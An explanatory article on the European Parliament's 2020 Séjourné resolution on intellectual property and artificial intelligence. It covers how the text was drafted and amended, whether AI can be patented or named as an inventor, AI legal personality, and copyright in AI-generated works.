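# The European Parliament's 2020 resolution on intellectual property rights and artificial intelligence (the Séjourné report)

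## What is the 2020 resolution, and how was it made?

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union, adopted a resolution on intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies. In it, Parliament took positions on whether anyone can patent AI, whether a machine can be an inventor, who (if anyone) holds copyright in what AI produces, and what developers may do with other people's works and data. The resolution is not law. It is also called the Séjourné report, after Stéphane Séjourné, the French liberal who drafted it as rapporteur for the Committee on Legal Affairs. A rapporteur is the member who writes a committee's report and negotiates it through to a vote.

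Parliament wrote the resolution because it thought the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not considered the protection of intellectual property in the development of AI. On 19 February 2020 the Commission had published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document on how it meant to regulate the technology. Members made their complaint in paragraph 1 of the adopted text, published in Dutch as *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2020). It seems a fair criticism of the White Paper, which is mostly about safety, liability and fundamental rights. It is less fair to the European Data Strategy, which the Commission published on the same day and members mentioned in the same paragraph. The committee amendments on Parltrack, an independent database of parliamentary records, show that Séjourné's own draft acknowledged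 that the Commission was already thinking about evaluating the intellectual property rules for data.

### What an own-initiative report can and cannot do

The Séjourné report is an own-initiative report, meaning that a parliamentary committee chose the subject and set out its views without a bill from the Commission, which has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. If the full Parliament agrees with such a report, the result is a non-binding resolution. It cannot create a right or amend a directive, and patent offices and courts are free to ignore it. Its use is political, because the Commission learns what a majority of Parliament wants before writing a proposal that Parliament will later vote on. COMMUNIA, in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026), notes that a later own-initiative report on copyright and AI also has no immediate legal consequences. The Council of the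 European Union, in *RESOLUTIONS and DECISIONS adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2020), counted 19 acts from the week of the Séjourné vote and classed 18 of them, including this resolution, as non-legislative.

Parliament also had a stronger tool, a request for the Commission to propose a law, and used it twice on the same day. The first request, led by the Spanish social democrat Ibán García del Blanco, was for a law on the ethical principles that developers and users of AI must follow. The second, led by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, was for a civil liability regime, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for a limited list of high-risk uses.

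Both of those were legislative own-initiative reports, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*. García del Blanco's report, published by the European Parliament as *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), has an annex of detailed recommendations for the proposal Parliament wanted. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to give reasons if it refuses such a request. Séjourné's report made no such formal request. His political group, Renew Europe, described him in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) as laying down principles "without pre-empting the debate", although he said that the European framework was "not adapted to tomorrow's technologies".

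Much of the adopted text is more cautious than bold, and it contains rather few finished rules. The European Parliament asked for an impact assessment in paragraph 5, a sector-by-sector assessment in paragraph 9, and an assessment of how AI affects each existing type of intellectual property right in paragraph 10.

### The rights at issue

Intellectual property covers several separate rights, which have different conditions and last for different lengths of time. Four matter most here, and a company that sells AI software for reading X-rays could easily rely on all four.

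A patent gives its holder the exclusive right to exploit a new and non-obvious invention, normally for up to twenty years, in exchange for a published description of how the invention works. The company might patent a technical method for sharpening faint scans. Copyright needs no registration and protects how an author expresses ideas, but not the ideas themselves. In the EU, the work must be original, meaning its author's own intellectual creation. The company's program code qualifies much as a novel does, but a competitor may write different code that does the same job.

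A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The settings that the company's engineers use to train the system could be a trade secret, as long as nobody leaks them or works them out independently. The database right, which the EU created in 1996, protects a substantial investment in assembling, checking or presenting the contents of a database, even if none of the contents are original. It could cover the company's archive of labelled scans.

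### From draft to vote

Séjourné's draft appeared in April 2020 and the amendments followed in May, according to *EP suggest amendments to draft AI and IPR report* by the law firm Slaughter and May. In his explanatory statement, reproduced by the legal blog Barnold Law (2020), Séjourné emphasized sharing data generated in the EU as a way to stimulate innovation.

Six shadow rapporteurs followed the report for the other political groups: Andrzej Halicki for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Tiemo Wölken for the Socialists and Democrats, Patrick Breyer for the Greens, Luisa Regimenti for the nationalist Identity and Democracy, Angel Dzhambazki for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), and Emmanuel Maurel for the Left. Three other committees wrote non-binding opinions for the lead committee. According to Parltrack, the internal market committee's opinion dates from 8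 July and the transport committee's from 13 July.

Members tabled 312 amendments, but 170 of them were to the other committees' draft opinions, not to Séjourné's text.

| Committee | Drafting member | Amendments | Date (2020) | Text under amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and Education | Sabine Verheyen (EPP) | 70 | 8 April | Draft opinion |
| Internal Market and Consumer Protection | Adam Bielan (ECR) | 47 | 7 May | Draft opinion |
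| Transport and Tourism | Andor Deli (EPP) | 53 | 19 May | Draft opinion |
| Legal Affairs | Stéphane Séjourné (Renew) | 142 | 27 May | Draft resolution |

The opinions explain some passages that otherwise look out of place. Paragraph 8 of the resolution, on the transparency of streaming services' algorithms, has little to do with intellectual property; it closely follows an amendment from the culture committee. The transport committee was the source of paragraph 2, on the benefits of AI for transport and tourism, and of a passage in paragraph 11 on standard-essential patents (patents a company must use to comply with a technical standard). The internal market committee contributed the remark in paragraph 9 that AI lets small companies as well as large ones build market-leading products. Legal Affairs members also made additions, and one of their amendments became paragraph 3. It asks that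 any EU framework for AI be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each state has to write into its national law.

At the end of September, the Legal Affairs Committee approved compromise amendments, which merge competing amendments into wording that several groups can accept. It adopted the report on 1 October and tabled it for the plenary the next day. According to the European Parliament's summary of that stage, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), the committee wanted an intellectual property system fit for the digital age and strong safeguards against abuse of the patent system.

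Parliament debated the intellectual property report in plenary on 19 October, in a joint debate with the two other reports on AI and three on the planned Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (European Parliament, 2020). Alex Agius Saliba, who spoke first, said it was the first debate Parliament had held by digital means so that all members could take part.

On the 20th, members voted separately on paragraph 9 and on two parts of paragraph 18, and then on the resolution as a whole. It passed by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions, so about 89 per cent of those voting supported it. The summary of the plenary vote, the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), doesn't include a breakdown by political group or the opponents' reasons. With a majority that size, most of the large groups must have voted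 for it.

The official date of the resolution's approval is 20 October 2020, but some accounts get it wrong. *IP Rights and AI* (2020), by the International Trademark Association (INTA), gives 21 October. INTA represents brand owners and had an interest in the outcome. It reported that the text included provisions it had sought on the registration and enforcement of rights.

It is hard to establish how the Commission responded to the resolution. A 2010 agreement between the two institutions commits the Commission to report in writing, within three months, on what it has done about the requests in a resolution. Parltrack's file on the 2020 resolution has no entry for a Commission response, whereas its file on Parliament's 2021 resolution about intellectual property has one, numbered SP(2022)91. The missing entry does not prove that the Commission never answered, but without a formal reply,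 the file does not show which of Parliament's requests the Commission accepted. Such replies can be quite specific. When the European Commission (2026) responded to Parliament's March 2026 resolution on copyright and AI, it went through the copyright duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models and pointed to a pending Court of Justice case on the text and data mining exception.

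### The two distinctions in paragraph 14

Most of the resolution's positions depend on two distinctions in paragraph 14, which had no equivalent in Séjourné's draft. In a recital, one of the introductory clauses that give a text's reasons, he had written only that it is "sometimes difficult to distinguish between assisted creation and AI-generated creation". In the adopted recital, members wrote that it is important to distinguish them.

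An AI-assisted creation is one that a person makes with AI as a tool, such as a photograph from which the photographer has erased a stranger using an AI program. Parliament considered that existing intellectual property law still applies to such work. An AI-generated creation is one that a system produces autonomously, such as background music that a program composes for a shop without anyone choosing the notes. Parliament thought these creations raised new problems about who owns them, who counts as the inventor, what remuneration would be fair, and whether a few companies might come to control the market.

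The resolution's wording on AI-assisted and AI-generated creations comes from at least two amendments listed on Parltrack. A Legal Affairs Committee amendment stated that only AI-generated creations raise new regulatory challenges. Another, from the culture committee, stated that the current copyright framework still applies where AI merely assists an author. In the final text, members widened the second point from copyright to intellectual property in general.

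Many works fall between those a person makes using AI as a tool and those AI generates. For example, someone might give an image generator twenty successive instructions, discard thirty-nine pictures and keep the fortieth. Paragraph 14 contains no test for classifying that picture. In paragraph 9, Parliament named the level of human intervention and the autonomy of the AI as factors to weigh, and asked for more research on how to evaluate human input. One Legal Affairs amendment went further and would have declared that AI's capacity to learn by itself always involves some human intervention. Read strictly, that would have left almost nothing in the AI-generated category, and members did not include it in the adopted recitals. The problem became more pressing in 2022, when the image generators that put millions of people in this middle position reached the public.

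Paragraph 14 also separates rights that protect AI technology from rights in what the technology produces. Digital Watch, in *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopts reports on AI* (2020), highlighted this distinction as one of the report's main points. For example, the company behind a translation app can hold copyright in the app's code and perhaps a patent on a method it uses. Neither right determines who, if anyone, owns the Italian version of a menu that a restaurant produces with the app.

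A Legal Affairs amendment gave an economic reason for separating rights in AI systems from rights in their output. If AI creations came onto the market, they could reduce human creators' earnings and concentrate the market in favour of the owners of AI systems. Giving those owners the rights to everything their systems produced would make this worse, because a company with one successful program could accumulate rights in enormous numbers of works that nobody there had created. The separation also let Parliament favour strong protection for developers while refusing AI systems legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties) and retreating from Séjourné's initial openness to copyright in their output.

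This separation is also weak when an AI system writes the code for another AI system, because that code is both output and AI technology. Paragraph 14 gives no guidance on which set of rules should take priority in that case.

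## Can AI be patented, and can an AI be an inventor or hold rights?

According to the resolution, an AI model cannot be patented on its own but can be part of a patentable invention. In recital G, the European Parliament reasoned that AI systems consist of computational models and algorithms, which count as mathematical methods under the European Patent Convention and so are not patentable as such. Mathematical methods and computer programs can still be protected as part of an AI system that helps produce a "further technical effect". European examiners use that phrase for an effect, such as steadier braking in a car, that goes beyond the ordinary electrical activity of a computer running a program. Parliament also asked for a thorough assessment of the effects such patents would have.

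This restates existing law, which Parliament had no power to change. The Convention is a 1973 treaty, not EU legislation. Its 39 member states include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey, and the European Patent Office (EPO), which applies it, is not an EU body. Even the unitary patent, which has been available since June 2023 and covers participating EU countries, begins as a patent the EPO grants under the Convention. The unitary patent did not yet exist in October 2020, so it is a little odd that members wrote in recital E about protecting the Union's patent system from abuse.

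Recital G is a compromise between proposals by Patrick Breyer, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, and Axel Voss of the EPP. Breyer wanted a statement that AI technologies are mathematical methods "and are therefore not subject to patent protection" (Parltrack, *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2015(INI)*). Voss proposed the words "as such" and the reference to a further technical effect (Parltrack, *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2015(INI)*). The recital is closer to what Voss wanted, because "as such" greatly weakens Breyer's conclusion. In paragraph 11, Séjourné's draft had stated that innovations in AI are patentable if they meet the usual criteria. Voss wanted to open the paragraph with that statement and Breyer wanted to change "if" to "only if", but members left it out.

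### What makes an AI invention technical?

Under European patent law, an invention must have technical character, meaning that it solves a technical problem by technical means. The European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners treat the use of a neural network in a heart monitor to identify irregular heartbeats as technical. In describing the office's 2018 guidance on AI, the legal news service JD Supra contrasted the heart monitor with software that classifies text documents solely by their textual content, which the office did not accept as technical.

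The European Patent Office distinguishes the heart monitor's network from the text classifier by the purpose of their output, even though the two could have the same architecture and the classifier could be more cleverly engineered. The heart monitor measures something physical, while the classifier sorts documents by meaning, which the office treats as a linguistic task. The current edition of the office's guidelines, which took effect on 1 April 2026, still uses the heart monitor as the example in the relevant chapter, *List of exclusions* (European Patent Office, 2026).

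Applicants cannot get around this by using technical terms. The European Patent Office warns its examiners that a term like "neural network" may refer only to an abstract model. Training the model on data does not make it less abstract. Stating a vague purpose does not help either, and JD Supra gave "controlling a technical system" as an example of one that is too generic.

Paragraph 11 of the resolution makes the test sound easier than it is. It states that if an invention is a technical device, or a method that uses technical means, its purpose as a whole is technical and it may therefore be patentable. An ordinary computer is a technical means, so on that reading almost any AI program would pass. At the EPO, using a computer only gets an application past the exclusion for mathematical methods and programs. Examiners then ask whether the invention involves an inventive step, counting only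 the features that help to solve a technical problem. A laptop with a clever new program for sorting letters by subject fails at this point because the sorting method is not technical and the laptop is an ordinary one.

The summary of patent law in paragraph 12 is also imprecise. Members wrote that an invention must be new, must not be obvious, and must involve an inventive step. Under the Convention, an invention involves an inventive step if it is not obvious to a skilled person, so they listed one condition twice. They left out industrial application, which is also required but is seldom a difficult condition for AI.

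National authorities also have to interpret these exclusions, and their interpretations can change. The British courts spent several years considering how the exclusions applied to a neural network that recommends music, in a case brought by the company Emotional Perception AI. After the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2026, the UK Intellectual Property Office withdrew its *Scenarios applying the guidelines for examining patent applications for AI*, which it had updated the year before.

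### How many AI patents, and in whose hands?

Séjourné thought European start-ups needed to know that they could patent AI inventions. According to his explanatory statement, in Barnold Law's *AI and IP frameworks in the EU* (2020), applications to the EPO on core AI technologies (inventions directly related to how AI itself works) rose from 396 in 2010 to 1,264 in 2017. He described this as more than tripling in a decade, though it took only seven years. He also noted that some countries outside the EU were filing more.

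No later figure is directly comparable with these. The EPO's annual statistics count AI under computer technology, a much wider field with about 16,800 applications in 2024, and many applications never become patents. The resolution does not include Séjourné's numbers and states only, in a recital Voss proposed, that an increasing number of AI-related patents were being granted.

In paragraph 21, the European Parliament noted intensive patenting of AI in transport and feared a wave of lawsuits that could damage the industry and even affect road safety. One Legal Affairs amendment in the Parltrack file described patent assertion entities, firms that make no products and buy up patents in order to sue innovative companies for high settlement fees, and called on the Commission to reassess its guidance on them. Members kept the general concern about abuse but dropped both the description and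 the request, which left the text too vague for the Commission to act on.

### Describing an invention that is hard to explain

Paragraph 12 of the resolution notes that patent law requires a comprehensive description of the underlying technology, which may be difficult to provide for some AI because its reasoning is so complex. A neural network may contain millions of numerical weights that nobody chose individually, and its engineers may be unable to explain why it flagged one heartbeat as abnormal and not the next.

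This is a real problem, but members slightly misdescribed it. The Convention requires a description clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention, but not an explanation of why it works. Many drugs received patents before anyone understood how they worked. For AI, the harder question is whether another engineer could build a network that does the same job, and that often depends on the training data.

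An EPO board of appeal ruled on this point in May 2020, five months before Parliament voted. The application in case T 161/18 was for a method that used a neural network to estimate the pressure in the aorta from a blood pressure curve measured elsewhere on the body. The applicant had written only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. The board found this insufficient because the application did not disclose which data were suitable or include a usable data set. Since 2024 the EPO has told applicants in its guidelines to disclose the characteristics of the training data if the technical effect depends on them, though usually not the data set itself. A company that regards its data as a trade secret may therefore prefer not to apply for a patent.

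Tiemo Wölken, the shadow rapporteur for the Socialists and Democrats, proposed noting in this paragraph that the threshold of patentability for AI inventions could be lower in socially beneficial areas such as healthcare, the environment and education (Parltrack, *17 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2020/2015(INI)*). Members did not adopt the amendment, which was probably wise. Parliament cannot lower a threshold in the Convention, and a lower threshold would also produce more monopolies in the areas where Wölken wanted the public to benefit.

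Opaque reasoning is also a problem for examiners, since patent offices use AI to search for earlier inventions. In paragraph 16, members accepted such uses but insisted that a human check each case before an office grants a right.

### Why did Parliament refuse AI legal personality?

A company can own a patent because it has legal personality. In paragraph 13, members rejected legal personality for AI because they thought it would harm the incentives of human creators. They also noted that automating the production of artistic content can raise questions about who owns the rights in that content.

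Séjourné's draft had the opening and conclusion of this argument but no reason connecting them. Amendment 94, which Parltrack lists under Wölken's name, supplied the reason by adding a reference to "the negative impact of such possibility on the incentives for human creators". The limit to artistic content matches Breyer's amendment 95. Séjourné had written about the creative process in general, so the narrower wording removed inventions from the part about ownership.

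The incentive argument is weak. Suppose a composer sells background music to shops, and one shop switches to an AI program. The composer loses that sale whether the rights in the new track belong to the program, its developer, the shop or nobody. The composer may even be worst off if nobody owns the track, because other shops can then copy it for free. A program also would not compose more music because it was entitled to royalties.

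Wölken could have argued that rights over AI output are dangerous because whoever holds them can sue. If every machine-made tune had an owner, human composers would have to worry about infringing millions of tunes. This is a reason to limit the protection of AI output, but it has little to do with legal personality, because a company that owned the tunes could sue as easily as an AI could.

Other amendments made the economic point without mentioning personality. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, warned the internal market committee that AI creations could distort prices and pay in the cultural sector "to the detriment of human creators", according to Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2015(INI)*. He also tabled Legal Affairs amendment 96, which gave an economic reason for separating rights in AI systems from rights in their output. Wölken himself, in amendment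 110, advised caution about protecting AI-generated work because it could compete with human authors. These arguments are better than the one in paragraph 13 because they concern the output and who profits from it.

Letting an AI hold rights also raises more practical objections. Stanford Law School's *Do AI Entities Need Rights?* (2019) asks how anyone would enforce a patent owned by an AI, since the AI would also need standing to bring a case. A company has people who can instruct lawyers, negotiate a licence and pay costs if it loses. An AI that owned a patent would need people to do the same for it, and it is hard to see the advantage over making those people, or their company, the owner.

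### The "electronic persons" of 2017

Parliament had been more open to legal personality three years earlier. In a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, it asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", as quoted in the essay *Tool or Colleague?*. This was one of several options for the Commission to study, and its purpose was to compensate victims, not to let robots own patents or copyrights.

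It still caused alarm, and hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against it. They argued that a robot's legal status could not be based on that of a human, because the robot would then have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. Nor could it be based on that of a company, because people represent and direct a company. Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm, thought their reasoning was sound.

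By 2020 Parliament had dropped the idea of legal personality for AI. The intellectual property resolution cites the 2017 resolution in its preamble, as Breyer had proposed, but does not acknowledge departing from it. The civil liability resolution, adopted the same day, comes closer to an explanation. It states that AI systems do not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

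In 2019, the Commission's expert group on liability similarly saw no need to give AI legal personality, even for fully autonomous technologies. Stanford Law School called this view only partially correct, because it may be impossible to trace harm from some very advanced applications back to a person. The objection has some force, but it does not follow that the AI should be liable. An AI with no money cannot compensate anyone, so somebody would have to fund or insure it, and a legislator could place that duty directly on the operator.

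The liability argument is also more useful for intellectual property than the incentive argument. If there is nearly always a person who built or ran the system, that person is a candidate for any rights in its output. There may well be several such people, though, and then the law needs a rule for choosing between them.

### Who is the inventor of what an AI invents?

In paragraph 15, members wrote that technical creations generated by AI must be protected under intellectual property law to encourage investment and improve legal certainty. This is one of the firmest statements in the resolution. Séjourné had asked only that "consideration" be given to protecting technical and artistic creations. Members went further than he had on technical creations, but they became more doubtful about artistic works because EU copyright requires originality and ties it to a human author.

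The sentence may also go further than some of its sources. Its aims of encouraging investment and improving legal certainty follow Wölken's amendment 100, but Wölken had changed Séjourné's phrase "generated by AI" to creations made with the assistance of AI. In the adopted text, those aims support protection for AI-generated creations. Voss, however, had suggested in amendment 104 that AI-generated output could be equivalent to inventions and qualify for patents.

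The resolution does not say who the inventor of an AI-generated invention would be, though a European patent application has to name one. Paragraph 14 lists inventorship among the unsolved problems of AI-generated creations, which it distinguishes from human creations made with AI assistance. On a strict reading of that distinction, an AI-generated invention has no human inventor. It could still be a trade secret, which doesn't need an inventor but gives weaker protection than a patent.

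The European Parliament's press release after the committee vote, *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, stated that AI should not have legal personality and that only humans should therefore count as inventors. The resolution contains no such sentence. The inference is also incomplete, because companies have legal personality and still cannot be inventors under the Convention. They acquire the right to a patent from the inventors, usually their employees. Refusing legal personality to AI is enough to rule it out as an inventor, but it leaves open who, if anyone, should be named instead.

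The EPO was already dealing with this question. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed two patent applications, one for a food container with a fractal surface and one for a flashing light that attracts attention. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor and said it had produced both inventions autonomously. The EPO refused the applications in January 2020, before Séjourné had published his draft. Its Legal Board of Appeal dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2021, in decision J 8/20.

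The board's main reason was that under the Convention the inventor must be a person with legal capacity, and DABUS is not one. In a fallback request, Thaler named no inventor and claimed the patent as the machine's owner and creator. The board rejected that too, because the right to a European patent belongs to the inventor or to someone who has acquired it from the inventor, and owning a machine does not meet either condition.

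The board also thought it arguable that AI-generated inventions are patentable in principle, because how an invention was made is not part of the test. If so, some inventions could qualify for a patent that nobody has a right to. A year earlier, in paragraph 15, Parliament had asked for protection for such inventions but had not proposed who should receive it.

In practice, applicants can easily avoid the problem by naming a human inventor. The board knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor, and the EPO does not check whether the named person really invented anything. In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly held that an applicant can and must name a human inventor even when an AI system helped to find the invention. It let Thaler name himself with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. In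 June 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court refused to let DABUS be named as the inventor but accepted Thaler's alternative request to be named himself.

These rulings make the gap in paragraph 15 smaller than it looked in 2020, because they found a human contribution where the applicant had insisted there was none. That is close to Breyer's rejected suggestion that an AI's self-learning always involves some human intervention. But Thaler built, owned and ran DABUS, so nobody else was claiming the inventions. A company that rents a model from one firm, trains it on a second firm's data and has an employee type in the problem could face three rival claims, and the DABUS decisions offer little help in choosing between them.

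## Can a work made by AI have copyright, and who would own it?

In April 2020, Séjourné proposed that some AI-generated artistic works could have copyright. Parliament reversed this position in October, when members voted for a text stating that works an AI creates autonomously might not qualify for copyright.

### Séjourné's proposal

In paragraph 10 of his draft, reproduced in *AI and IP frameworks in the EU*, Séjourné wrote that certain AI-generated works "can be regarded as equivalent to intellectual works" and could therefore have copyright. Whoever lawfully prepared and published such a work would own the rights, unless the designer of the technology had expressly reserved the right to use the work in that way. For example, a café owner who had a program compose a jingle and put it online would hold the copyright despite choosing none of the notes, unless the program's developer had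 reserved that use in its terms. Séjourné did not say who would own the jingle if the developer had done so.

A 1988 British statute had already given the copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation.

Séjourné was more cautious in his explanatory statement than in his paragraph 10, proposing only to assess whether such a right was advisable. He admitted that originality could be an obstacle, since an original work carries the imprint of its author's personality. But he thought the law was moving towards "an objective concept of relative novelty", under which a work would only have to be distinguishable from earlier works. One could then judge the result and ignore the process. His example was the Next Rembrandt, a new portrait in Rembrandt's style that an AI generated from digitised copies of 346 of the painter's works.

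Séjourné also worried that the singer of an AI-composed song might have no rights. Singers and musicians have related rights, which are separate from the composer's copyright and let them control recordings of their performances. He argued that these rights presuppose copyright in the work performed. This is not quite correct, because a pianist who records a Mozart sonata has a performer's rights even though nobody holds copyright in the sonata. International law does require the performance to be of a literary or artistic work, and a song without a human author may not count as one. But a legislator could close that gap by widening the definition of a performer, without giving anyone a monopoly over the song.

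### How members changed it

Slaughter and May called the distinction between human and AI-generated works a particularly controversial theme of the amendments. Breyer's amendment 101, on Parltrack, reversed the draft's position most completely. He argued that the continental European tradition ties authorship to the author's personality and reserves it for natural persons, so an AI could not be an author and nothing it produced should be eligible for copyright. He added that authors were often badly paid already, and that a new category of protected works competing with theirs would make this worse.

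The Socialists and Democrats disagreed among themselves. In amendment 98, also on Parltrack, Benifei proposed deleting paragraph 10. In amendment 96, he warned of market distortion and concentration and stressed that intellectual property rights protect work by humans. In amendment 110, Wölken advised caution, partly because protecting entirely autonomous creations could undermine the principle of originality.

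Two of their colleagues wanted to keep the proposal with changes. García del Blanco would have protected AI-generated works where the creative results were the same or similar, and wanted the owner to be someone who "creates, prepares and publishes" the work (Parltrack, *11 Amendments of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO related to 2020/2015(INI)*). In amendment 102, Eva Kaili, a Greek social democrat, added that AI-generated content derived from protected works needs the copyright holders' permission unless an exception applies (Parltrack, *7 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2020/2015(INI)*).

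Some members on the right preferred to postpone the decision. In amendment 108, József Szájer, a Hungarian member of the EPP, asked for an assessment of whether AI-generated works could qualify for copyright and who might own them (Parltrack, *3 Amendments of József SZÁJER related to 2020/2015(INI)*). Gunnar Beck, of the far-right Alternative for Germany, made a similar suggestion in amendment 105 (Parltrack, *9 Amendments of Gunnar BECK related to 2020/2015(INI)*).

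### What paragraph 15 provides

The compromise draws on most of these proposals. In paragraph 15 of the resolution, the European Parliament considered that works created autonomously by artificial agents and robots might not be eligible for copyright. Its reasons, which are close to Breyer's, were that originality relates to a natural person and that the concept of an intellectual creation is linked to its creator's personality. But members softened his conclusion, which was that AI output shall not be eligible.

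If AI-generated works do qualify for copyright, members wanted the Commission to support uniform copyright rules for them throughout the Union. The approach should be evidence-based, technologically neutral and horizontal, meaning the same across sectors. The culture committee had discussed similar wording. A horizontal approach fits awkwardly with paragraph 9, where members asked for an assessment sector by sector.

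Finally, members recommended that any rights should go only to natural or legal persons who had created the work lawfully. If the work used copyright-protected material, the copyright holder must also have given permission, unless an exception or limitation to copyright applied. The European Parliament's English summary makes this rule sound firmer than it is by omitting the exceptions and the possibility that there are no rights to own. Renew Europe was more misleading when it announced, on the day of the committee vote, that autonomously generated works "should be eligible for protection". This was true of technical creations but not of songs or pictures.

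The ownership rule is hard to apply to the AI-generated works it was supposed to cover, because it requires the owner to have created the work, and these are by definition works that no person created. Séjourné's version avoided this difficulty by giving ownership to whoever prepared and published the work, since someone can prepare and publish a jingle without creating it. After members added the requirement to have created the work, the rule could cover only works with a human creator, which already had an owner under ordinary copyright law.

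The condition about permission could have made more difference. Someone who translates a novel without permission infringes the novelist's copyright, but in many countries the translation can still be an original work. Under paragraph 15, a translator who did the same with AI would own nothing. It is also unclear what counts as using protected material. A user can see that a generated picture contains a famous cartoon character, but cannot check whether the developer had permission for each of the millions of pictures in the training data. Kaili's wording was better on this point because it concerned content derived from protected works.

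### What the Court of Justice means by originality

The Court of Justice has worked out case by case what counts as an author's own intellectual creation. In *Infopaq* (2009), it held that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could qualify. In 2011 it held that a football match could not, because the rules of the game leave no room for creative freedom. The Court added a second condition in *Levola Hengelo* (2018), a dispute over the taste of a cheese spread, when it held that others must be able to identify the creation with sufficient precision and objectivity. Pictures and texts made by AI easily meet this condition, unlike a taste.

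The most useful precedent for AI is *Painer* (2011), about a photographer's portrait of a schoolgirl. The Court held that even a simple portrait can be original, because the photographer can make free and creative choices at several stages. She chooses the pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle when she takes the picture, and the developing technique or editing software afterwards. It does not matter that a machine records the image, as long as her choices show in it.

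These cases do not support the trend Séjourné thought he saw. In *Cofemel*, decided in September 2019, seven months before his draft, the Court held that a garment's aesthetic effect is not enough to make it a work. The garment must reflect its designer's free and creative choices. Two identical pictures could therefore have a different legal status if a person composed one and a program generated the other without creative direction, so Séjourné could not ignore the creative process and look only at the result.

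The Next Rembrandt was also a poor example for him, because it was an AI-assisted creation that needed no new rule. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz led a study of AI and intellectual property for the European Commission, and his team concluded that the portrait would qualify as a work under existing law. Hugenholtz (2025), in *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, sets out the four criteria they used. The output must belong to the literary, scientific or artistic domain, result from some human intellectual effort, involve creative choices by a human author, and express those choices. Most AI output meets the first two criteria, so disputes will usually be about the choices. The people behind the Next Rembrandt made many creative choices, including that the sitter should be a man in his thirties with facial hair, a hat and dark clothes.

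### Three pictures

The first picture is a holiday photograph that the photographer edited with AI to remove a stranger. Its originality comes from choices she made with the camera, so existing law applies under paragraph 14. She owns the copyright unless a contract or her employment gives it to somebody else. The small area of beach that the program filled in may not be protectable on its own, but that makes little practical difference.

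The second is an image made from a one-line prompt. In October 2023, the Municipal Court of Prague considered a law firm's claim to copyright in an AI image of two people signing a contract. According to Hugenholtz, the prompt asked for a formal setting, such as a Prague law office, with only the hands visible. The court found too little evidence that a human had created the image. It regarded the prompt as an unprotected idea at best, and held that the AI could not be the author.

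Paragraph 15 of the resolution also suggests that the image probably has no copyright for the firm to own. Under Séjourné's draft, the firm would have had a good claim to the copyright as the person who prepared and published the image. A rival that copied the image could then have infringed the firm's rights, even though the image took only a few seconds to request.

The third picture is the hard case. Someone gives an image generator twenty successive instructions, rejects most of the results, and then crops and recolours the one she likes. Hugenholtz divides this work into conception (deciding what to make), execution (producing drafts) and redaction (selecting, editing and finishing). The AI has largely taken over execution, but the user can still make creative choices in the other two phases. She may also use each draft to write a more precise instruction, so that the results gradually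 get closer to what she asks for. On this view she is the author, and paragraph 15 would let her own the work if she also met its condition about protected material.

The US Copyright Office took a stricter view in 2023 when it considered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with pictures made by the image generator Midjourney. It decided that prompts may influence a picture but do not dictate a specific result, so the user has too little control to be the picture's author. Hugenholtz thinks this reasoning misdescribes the way many artists work, and compares it to old misconceptions about photography.

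He is most convincing about users who edit the AI's output. If a user repaints the face and changes the composition, her choices are visible in the picture. Her claim to authorship is weaker if she only picks the prettiest of forty images, although Hugenholtz allows that choices at the final stage may sometimes be enough. The Court of Justice held in a 2012 case on football fixture lists that labour and skill alone do not make something original, so hours of prompting do not settle the matter. Even if she is the author, her copyright should cover only what reflects her choices, and a competitor might be free to copy a background to which she gave no thought.

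Courts will rarely examine these questions. Copyright arises without registration, so in most EU countries no office checks who made a picture, and under a 2004 directive, courts presume that the person whose name appears on a work is its author. If a publisher puts his own name on an AI-generated image, his opponent must show that no human made it. In practice, this is fairly close to Séjourné's proposal to give the rights to whoever prepares and publishes the work.

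### Does AI output need more protection?

The Commission published its study on 25 November 2020, five weeks after Parliament's vote. In *Study on Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Hugenholtz, Quintais and Gervais summarized the study's conclusions that EU copyright rules were flexible enough and that the state of AI did not justify immediate substantive changes. But they saw a possible case for harmonizing the rules on authorship and ownership of AI-assisted works, because the rules differ between member states. They also wanted more research on publishers who falsely claim authorship of AI output.

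The study disagrees with Parliament less than it seems to. It assumed that fully autonomous creation by AI did not exist and would not for the foreseeable future, so it treated AI as a tool used by humans, whereas Parliament's paragraph 15 deals with works that the Commission's experts thought did not exist.

Generative AI then arrived much sooner than the experts expected. Hugenholtz concedes that it was "barely a few footnotes" in the study, but he stands by the reasoning, which holds up fairly well. Someone could now set up a service that releases a hundred new songs every night on a single standing instruction. The study's criteria would still apply, and the songs would have no copyright if they expressed no human choices. The study's own example of output that would probably not qualify was an automated sports report without significant human editing.

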